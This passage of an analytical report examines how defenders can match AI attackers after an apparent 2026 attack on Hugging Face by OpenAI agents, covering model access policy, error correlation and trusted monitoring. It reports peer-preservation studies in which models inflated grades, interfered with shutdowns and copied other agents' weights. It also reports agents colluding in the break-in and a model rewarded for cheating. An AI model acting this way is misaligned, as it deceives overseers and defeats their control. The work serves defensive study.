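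Proofs have mostly been practical for small, critical components that rarely change. A supplier can verify such a component once, and all its customers benefit. A hospital with hundreds of old programs from different companies can't verify them itself. Brockman expects AI to make proofs much less work. If he is right, more software could get this protection, and attackers would gain nothing comparable from the same progress, but the old programs would remain in use for years.

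### Which of the attacker's advantages remain?

Balassone and colleagues list the usual reasons for expecting AI to favor attackers: an attacker needs only one success, repairs are slow and expensive, attackers lose little when an attack fails, and defenders have to keep their systems reliable. All of these can apply when both sides have the same model, but some matter only in certain parts of an attack.

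Needing only one success helps the attacker most when it is looking for a way in. As the example with 50 flaws shows, the defender has to fix nearly all of them to remove that advantage. Once the attacker is inside the network, the advantage partly shifts to the defender, who may need to notice only one of the attacker's steps. If an attack takes 32 steps and each has a 5 percent chance of setting off an alert, there is an 81 percent chance of at least one alert. A careful attacker will set off fewer alerts, and an alert helps only if someone understands it and acts on it. OpenAI had two real alerts before the attack on Hugging Face and still didn't prevent it.

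Defenders' slow repairs are the attacker's most dependable advantage. They hurt defenders even more when both sides have equally good models than when defenders have a better one, because the attacker can look for the same flaw on the same day.

An attacker that loses little by failing can try again, which helps when success depends partly on luck. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that an older, fairly small model solved more hacking puzzles when it could make repeated attempts and work for longer, though each addition helped less than the one before. Repetition doesn't help if there is nothing to find, as with the 80,000 failed password guesses on the military network. It is also less useful when a failed attempt alerts the defender, who can then block the attacker or fix the weakness. An attacker that searches for flaws in its own copy of the victim's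 software avoids this problem, because the defender can't see those failures.

Because defenders need reliability, a defending agent sometimes has to wait for a person before it disconnects a machine. This delay gives an attacker with an equal model an advantage that more computing power won't remove. A hospital can prepare for it by deciding which machines an agent may disconnect and keeping spares for the others, without knowing anything about the attacker's model.

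## Which models can defenders get, and can they trust them?

Even a company that knows its own network well needs a model to search its code and read its logs quickly. When Hugging Face sought that help in July 2026, hosted frontier models refused much of the work, and an existing disagreement about who should get which models became a public fight. The attack also raised the question of whether a defender can rely on a model closely related to its attacker, which was mostly left out of that fight.

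### The dispute over access

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants defenders to have capable models quickly and without conditions. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), he argued that attackers already use agents and ignore guardrails, while a company under attack needs tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code and an account that won't be flagged for it. He said an open model lets the company work "without asking anyone's permission".

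His co-founder Thomas Wolf made two proposals in the Financial Times in September, which 鲍 summarizes in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*. He proposed that developers share their safety research openly so they can learn from each other's mistakes, and that the AI community build open-weight models for defense and spread them widely before the next attack. The model that worked in July was a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had extended, and Hugging Face could set the model's guardrails itself. Wolf later said in Helsinki that a company can also quickly train an open model further for a specific task, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

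Wolf accepts that the same features help attackers. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The company has since taken down one marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remain. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, as does Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face and sells the chips people need to run these models.

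Joshua Saxe made a related case in June, before the attack, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves logs that could later expose the attacker's methods and targets. Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 removes this risk for attackers, because anyone with eight high-end chips can run it privately. Meanwhile, the United States had taken Mythos away from defenders, although a dedicated team watches that model for misuse around the clock. Saxe wants corporate security teams and the companies that make their tools to have the best models, even if attackers sometimes get them too.

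Saxe says defenders have fixed flaws found by frontier models far faster than attackers have exploited new zero-days. But Anthropic's figures from May show that only 6 percent of the open-source flaws it had disclosed had patches. Both could be true if few attackers were looking for those flaws yet. In that case, giving more attackers access to the best models could do a lot of damage before the flaws are patched.

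Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, two of the researchers who introduced the term "differential access", defend restriction but think developers and governments are wasting the time it gives them. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), published in June by the legal and security site Lawfare, they compare restriction to a lockdown. China's Covid controls worked for two years, but its vaccines were relatively weak and many old people had not taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended.

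They want governments to pay for three kinds of work:

- choosing which defenders to help first, either because they serve many customers or because an attack on them would do the most harm
- turning models into tools that a hospital or water company can use
- sending engineers to install those tools and help staff use them

A US program called UPGRADE already spends more than $40 million on finding and patching flaws in hospital systems, and one of its teams is building replicas of hospitals to test tools on. Ee and Kraprayoon admit that restricting access delays useful products, divides organizations into those with access and those without, and makes it hard for outsiders to check developers' claims.

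OpenAI and Anthropic still prefer to vet defenders. Approved defenders get a stronger model than an open one, and the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. OpenAI's program now covers incident response, which Hugging Face needed. The program would probably have worked in July, because the outside investigators at OpenAI did similar analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol after its classifiers were turned off.

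The approval requirement hurts defenders who have not been approved when an attack begins. Brockman tells companies to apply, and to practice on their own logs, before they need the model. That is good advice, but a small firm may never do it. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted almost 58 hours, so a week-long approval process would have been too late for a company that applied during the attack.

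The two camps agree on more than their arguments suggest. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed an open letter in July against banning open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had already signed it. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban either. He wants the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed, because he fears that attackers have a built-in advantage.

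Forlini reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already do. This marginal-risk reasoning holds when the attacker is a person who would otherwise use GLM-5.2, but not when the attacker is a model acting on its own.

### Does any of these proposals restore the lead?

The table uses the earlier formula to estimate roughly how much each kind of access is worth. It assumes that capability doubles every 4.7 months and that the best released model is five months ahead of the open model and three months behind the unreleased one. Each figure is the defender's capability divided by the attacker's, if the defender starts using its model immediately.

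| Defender's model | Attacker has the open model | Attacker has the best released model | Attacker is the unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Best released model | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| The same unreleased model | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Vetted access gives defenders back their lead over criminals who use open models. It gives them at most parity with an attacker who has the best released model. Against an unreleased model, defenders are behind even with the best access on offer, and further behind with an open model.

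Wolf's proposal therefore can't restore the lead, since attackers can use any open model too. It does give defenders a minimum level of capability that no developer can refuse them. That may be enough for some jobs, as it was when Hugging Face reconstructed the attack. Training an open model mainly to read logs or write patches would probably help defenders more than attackers, although someone could train it further to carry out attacks.

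Ee and Kraprayoon's program would help defenders adopt models faster. In the table, an organization with a six-month delay has a ratio of 0.27 against the unreleased model. If help with installation cut that delay to one month, the ratio would roughly double to 0.55, about the same improvement as moving from the open model to the best released one. The organization would still be behind, but many more organizations could benefit from this help than from membership in an exclusive program.

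### Sharing before internal use begins

To match an unreleased model, outside defenders would need help from its developer before internal use begins. The most direct help would be to share the model itself. In the table, this brings the ratio to 1.0, but only if the bank in the earlier example can use the model on the day testing starts. If the bank needs a month to set it up, it will still be unprepared for a model that escapes on the first day.

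Early sharing also creates new risks. The bank would be installing an untested model, possibly with access to its most sensitive systems, so it might let the attacker into its own network. Each additional organization that receives the model could also leak it. Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already tested, on the day it was announced.

The developer could instead share only what the model finds. It would run the model in an isolated system against copies of widely used software and report the flaws to the people who can fix them. Google has done something like this with Big Sleep, an AI agent it built to find flaws. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that in July 2025 the agent found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers knew about, in time for it to be patched.

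All the repairs could take up to 135 days under the usual disclosure schedule. A developer that waited that long before using each new model would fall almost one doubling of capability behind a competitor that didn't wait, and few companies would do that voluntarily. Searching for vulnerabilities also means using the model, so the developer needs good isolation before it has fixed anything.

A shorter list of repairs is more realistic. The developer could start with the software that separates the model from the internet, which at OpenAI included the package store. Fixing that software protects every possible victim at once, but it wouldn't have closed every route in July. A single search can miss flaws that a later one finds, and the agents also relied on logins that people had left exposed, which no software patch would have fixed.

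Advance notice would be even easier to provide, and defenders wouldn't need a model to use it. OpenAI could have told large platforms which addresses its hacking tests used and whom to call about them. Hugging Face had the package store's address in its evidence, so having a number to call might have shortened the confusion afterward, though it would not have prevented the break-in.

Current proposals for government oversight mostly come too late for this purpose. Amodei proposes testing models before release, and a US executive order in June created a government review at the same stage. OpenAI never planned to release the internal model that did most of the attacking, so a rule triggered by release might never have covered it.

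### Countries that can lose access

Defenders outside the United States and China can also lose their model because of a foreign government's decision. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed a license requirement that led Anthropic to disable Mythos and Fable, and foreign customers got no warning. The reported reason was that someone had found a way past the safeguards.

*Sovereign by necessity?* describes how access came back in stages. On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos. International customers got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. The interruption lasted 19 days, much longer than the attack on Hugging Face. The French president said European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

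A country that cannot count on American models might want to build its own. That would be very expensive, since the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares this to satellite navigation. The US had been an ally for decades, but Europe still built its own system, Galileo, because assurances about access to GPS were never fully credible.

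The paper recommends negotiated guarantees, regional cooperation, training, basic security, and domestic computers that can run open-weight models. The computers are the most useful of these in an emergency. If a French hospital loses its hosted model during an attack and switches to an open one that is five months behind, by the formula it keeps 48 percent of the capability it had. That is a serious loss, but the hospital can carry on if it already has the hardware and its staff have practiced with the open model.

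This protection depends on new open models continuing to appear. Most of the strongest come from China, which could stop its developers from publishing them. The Trump administration was also considering a ban on top Chinese models in July, according to an Axios report cited by Perrigo. Copies already downloaded would still work, but they would fall further behind every month. A hospital that relied on GLM-5.2 for a year after the supply stopped would therefore have much less protection than the 48 percent suggests.

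Being a US ally does not help a country against an internal model either. A model that escapes from a test in California can attack a hospital in Lyon as easily as a hospital in San Francisco. The French hospital may also be harder to warn, because the developer may have no relationship with it and no duty to report the incident to French authorities.

### Do related models miss the same things?

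If the attacker is a model, the strongest tool available to the defender may be a copy of it or a closely related model. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack and later did most of the analysis for the outside investigators. One risk is that related models may have the same blind spots, so a malicious command that looks harmless to one may also look harmless to another.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions:

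| Collection | Models | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, having the same maker raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while agreement was about 14 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same maker added about 7 points and higher accuracy about 5. So a defender can't assume that two excellent models from different companies will make different mistakes.

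Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91 percent, k is 0.5, halfway between independence and perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues' full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

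Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models grade the answers of others, and the graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a more capable Llama model's.

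These results come from exam questions and models that are now old. Wrong answers about chemistry may not predict missed lines in a server log, and a defender with the right logs can check many of its model's claims. Still, the trend is bad for defenders, who want the most capable models and also want them to fail in different ways.

Suppose two models each miss 10 percent of an intruder's commands. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same command only 1 percent of the time. If the second model misses half of what the first one missed, that figure rises to 5 percent. The second model is still worth having, but it adds much less than its owner might expect.

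A model similar to the attacker's can also help the defender. A copy of the attacker's model may be good at predicting what the attacker tried next. It would tend to find the same flaws too, but that helps only if the defender searches first.

### Would a model go easy on a copy of itself?

A defending model could also detect an attack by a related model and choose not to report or stop it. The closest evidence comes from experiments on "peer preservation", in which a model protects another AI system from shutdown without being told to.

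*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all eight models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect other AI agents from being shut down. In some tests, a model had to grade another agent's work, knowing that a failing grade would get the agent shut down, and some models inflated the grade. In other tests, models interfered with the shutdown or copied the agent's weights to another server. The models did these things more often when the other agent had been cooperative, at rates as high as 99 percent, but they sometimes protected uncooperative agents too.

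*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, retested five of the eight models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while some of Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. When the replication replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade, the four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI.

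That result makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation. The models may be reluctant to harm any colleague, or may give too much weight to a record of good cooperation. Neither study set out to test copies of the same model. An intruder also isn't a colleague with a good record, so the findings are more worrying for a developer whose agents work together every day than for a bank whose defending agent has never interacted with the attacker. In July, agents inside OpenAI did break rules to help one another, but they were working on related tasks and had been exchanging favors.

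There is also a good deal of evidence that copies do defensive work when asked. In the simulated networks where Opus 4.6 played both sides, when the defending agents controlled every machine, they locked the attacker out completely. The researchers weren't testing loyalty, and the defenders may not have known what was attacking them. But those results would be hard to explain if copies generally held back against each other.

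GPT-5.6 Sol's work for the outside investigators supports the same conclusion. They found no sign that it had lied about the attack, even though its own copies took part. It did lean toward the attackers' point of view, but that fits Goel and colleagues' finding about graders better than it fits a deliberate attempt to protect them. OpenAI also relies on its models for the first review of almost all its security alerts. It would have reason to stop if the models often covered for one another, although it might not notice every case.

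Most copies also stayed out of the July attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 percent of them used the message board. But nearly all the agents that had spent some hours on the board joined the break-in, and many of the others may have behaved well because they never came across it. A low rate of misbehavior in ordinary use may therefore not hold once an attacker can talk to the agents, so a company that runs many defending agents has reason to care about what messages reach them.

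### Does a model from another developer help?

Using another developer's model should help against faults that come from one company's training. OpenAI had accidentally rewarded its internal model for cheating, and a model trained elsewhere wouldn't have learned to cheat from those rewards. Hugging Face got this separation by accident when it used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by OpenAI's model.

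It is harder to say how much separation a defender gets. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems, which are closer to security work than exam questions are. Programs from the same model failed together most often. Taking a majority vote among programs from different models helped more than voting among programs from one model, but the gain was less than half what independent failures would have produced, and no combination did better than the best single model.

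*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) is a little more positive. It cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But it also explains that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are independent, because developers train on much of the same public data, sometimes build on the same base models, and check their work with the same tests.

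A buyer could instead measure how differently two models behave, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends. The bank might give both models records of past intrusions and see whether they miss the same steps. If one model misses password theft and the other misses changes to backups, the pair is useful even if both come from the same company. Past intrusions may not resemble an attack by a new model, so the test can rule out a bad pair more easily than it can prove a pair is good.

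If the bank combines the models' answers by majority vote, two weaker models can overrule a better one. For spotting attacks, it may be safer to investigate whenever any model raises an alarm, though staff would have more false alarms to check.

Switching developers helps less with peer preservation, a model's reluctance to act against other agents, because it appeared in models from several companies. The defender may also lose some capability if the other developer's model is weaker or refuses more security work. That loss can be acceptable, because a weaker, more trusted model can monitor a stronger one. Recognizing a suspicious action is often easier than planning it, though the weaker model will miss some suspicious actions.

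A company can limit the harm from choosing a bad model by giving it little power at first. Brockman suggests that a security team begin by letting an agent read old alerts and recommend what to do, while a person makes every decision. As the agent proves reliable, it can move to live alerts and then close narrowly defined false alarms on its own. This takes time. In one of the simulated networks, an agent with full control locked an intruder out within minutes, which an agent that can only read logs can't do. A company that isn't ready to give its agent that much control will need someone on call who can act almost as quickly.
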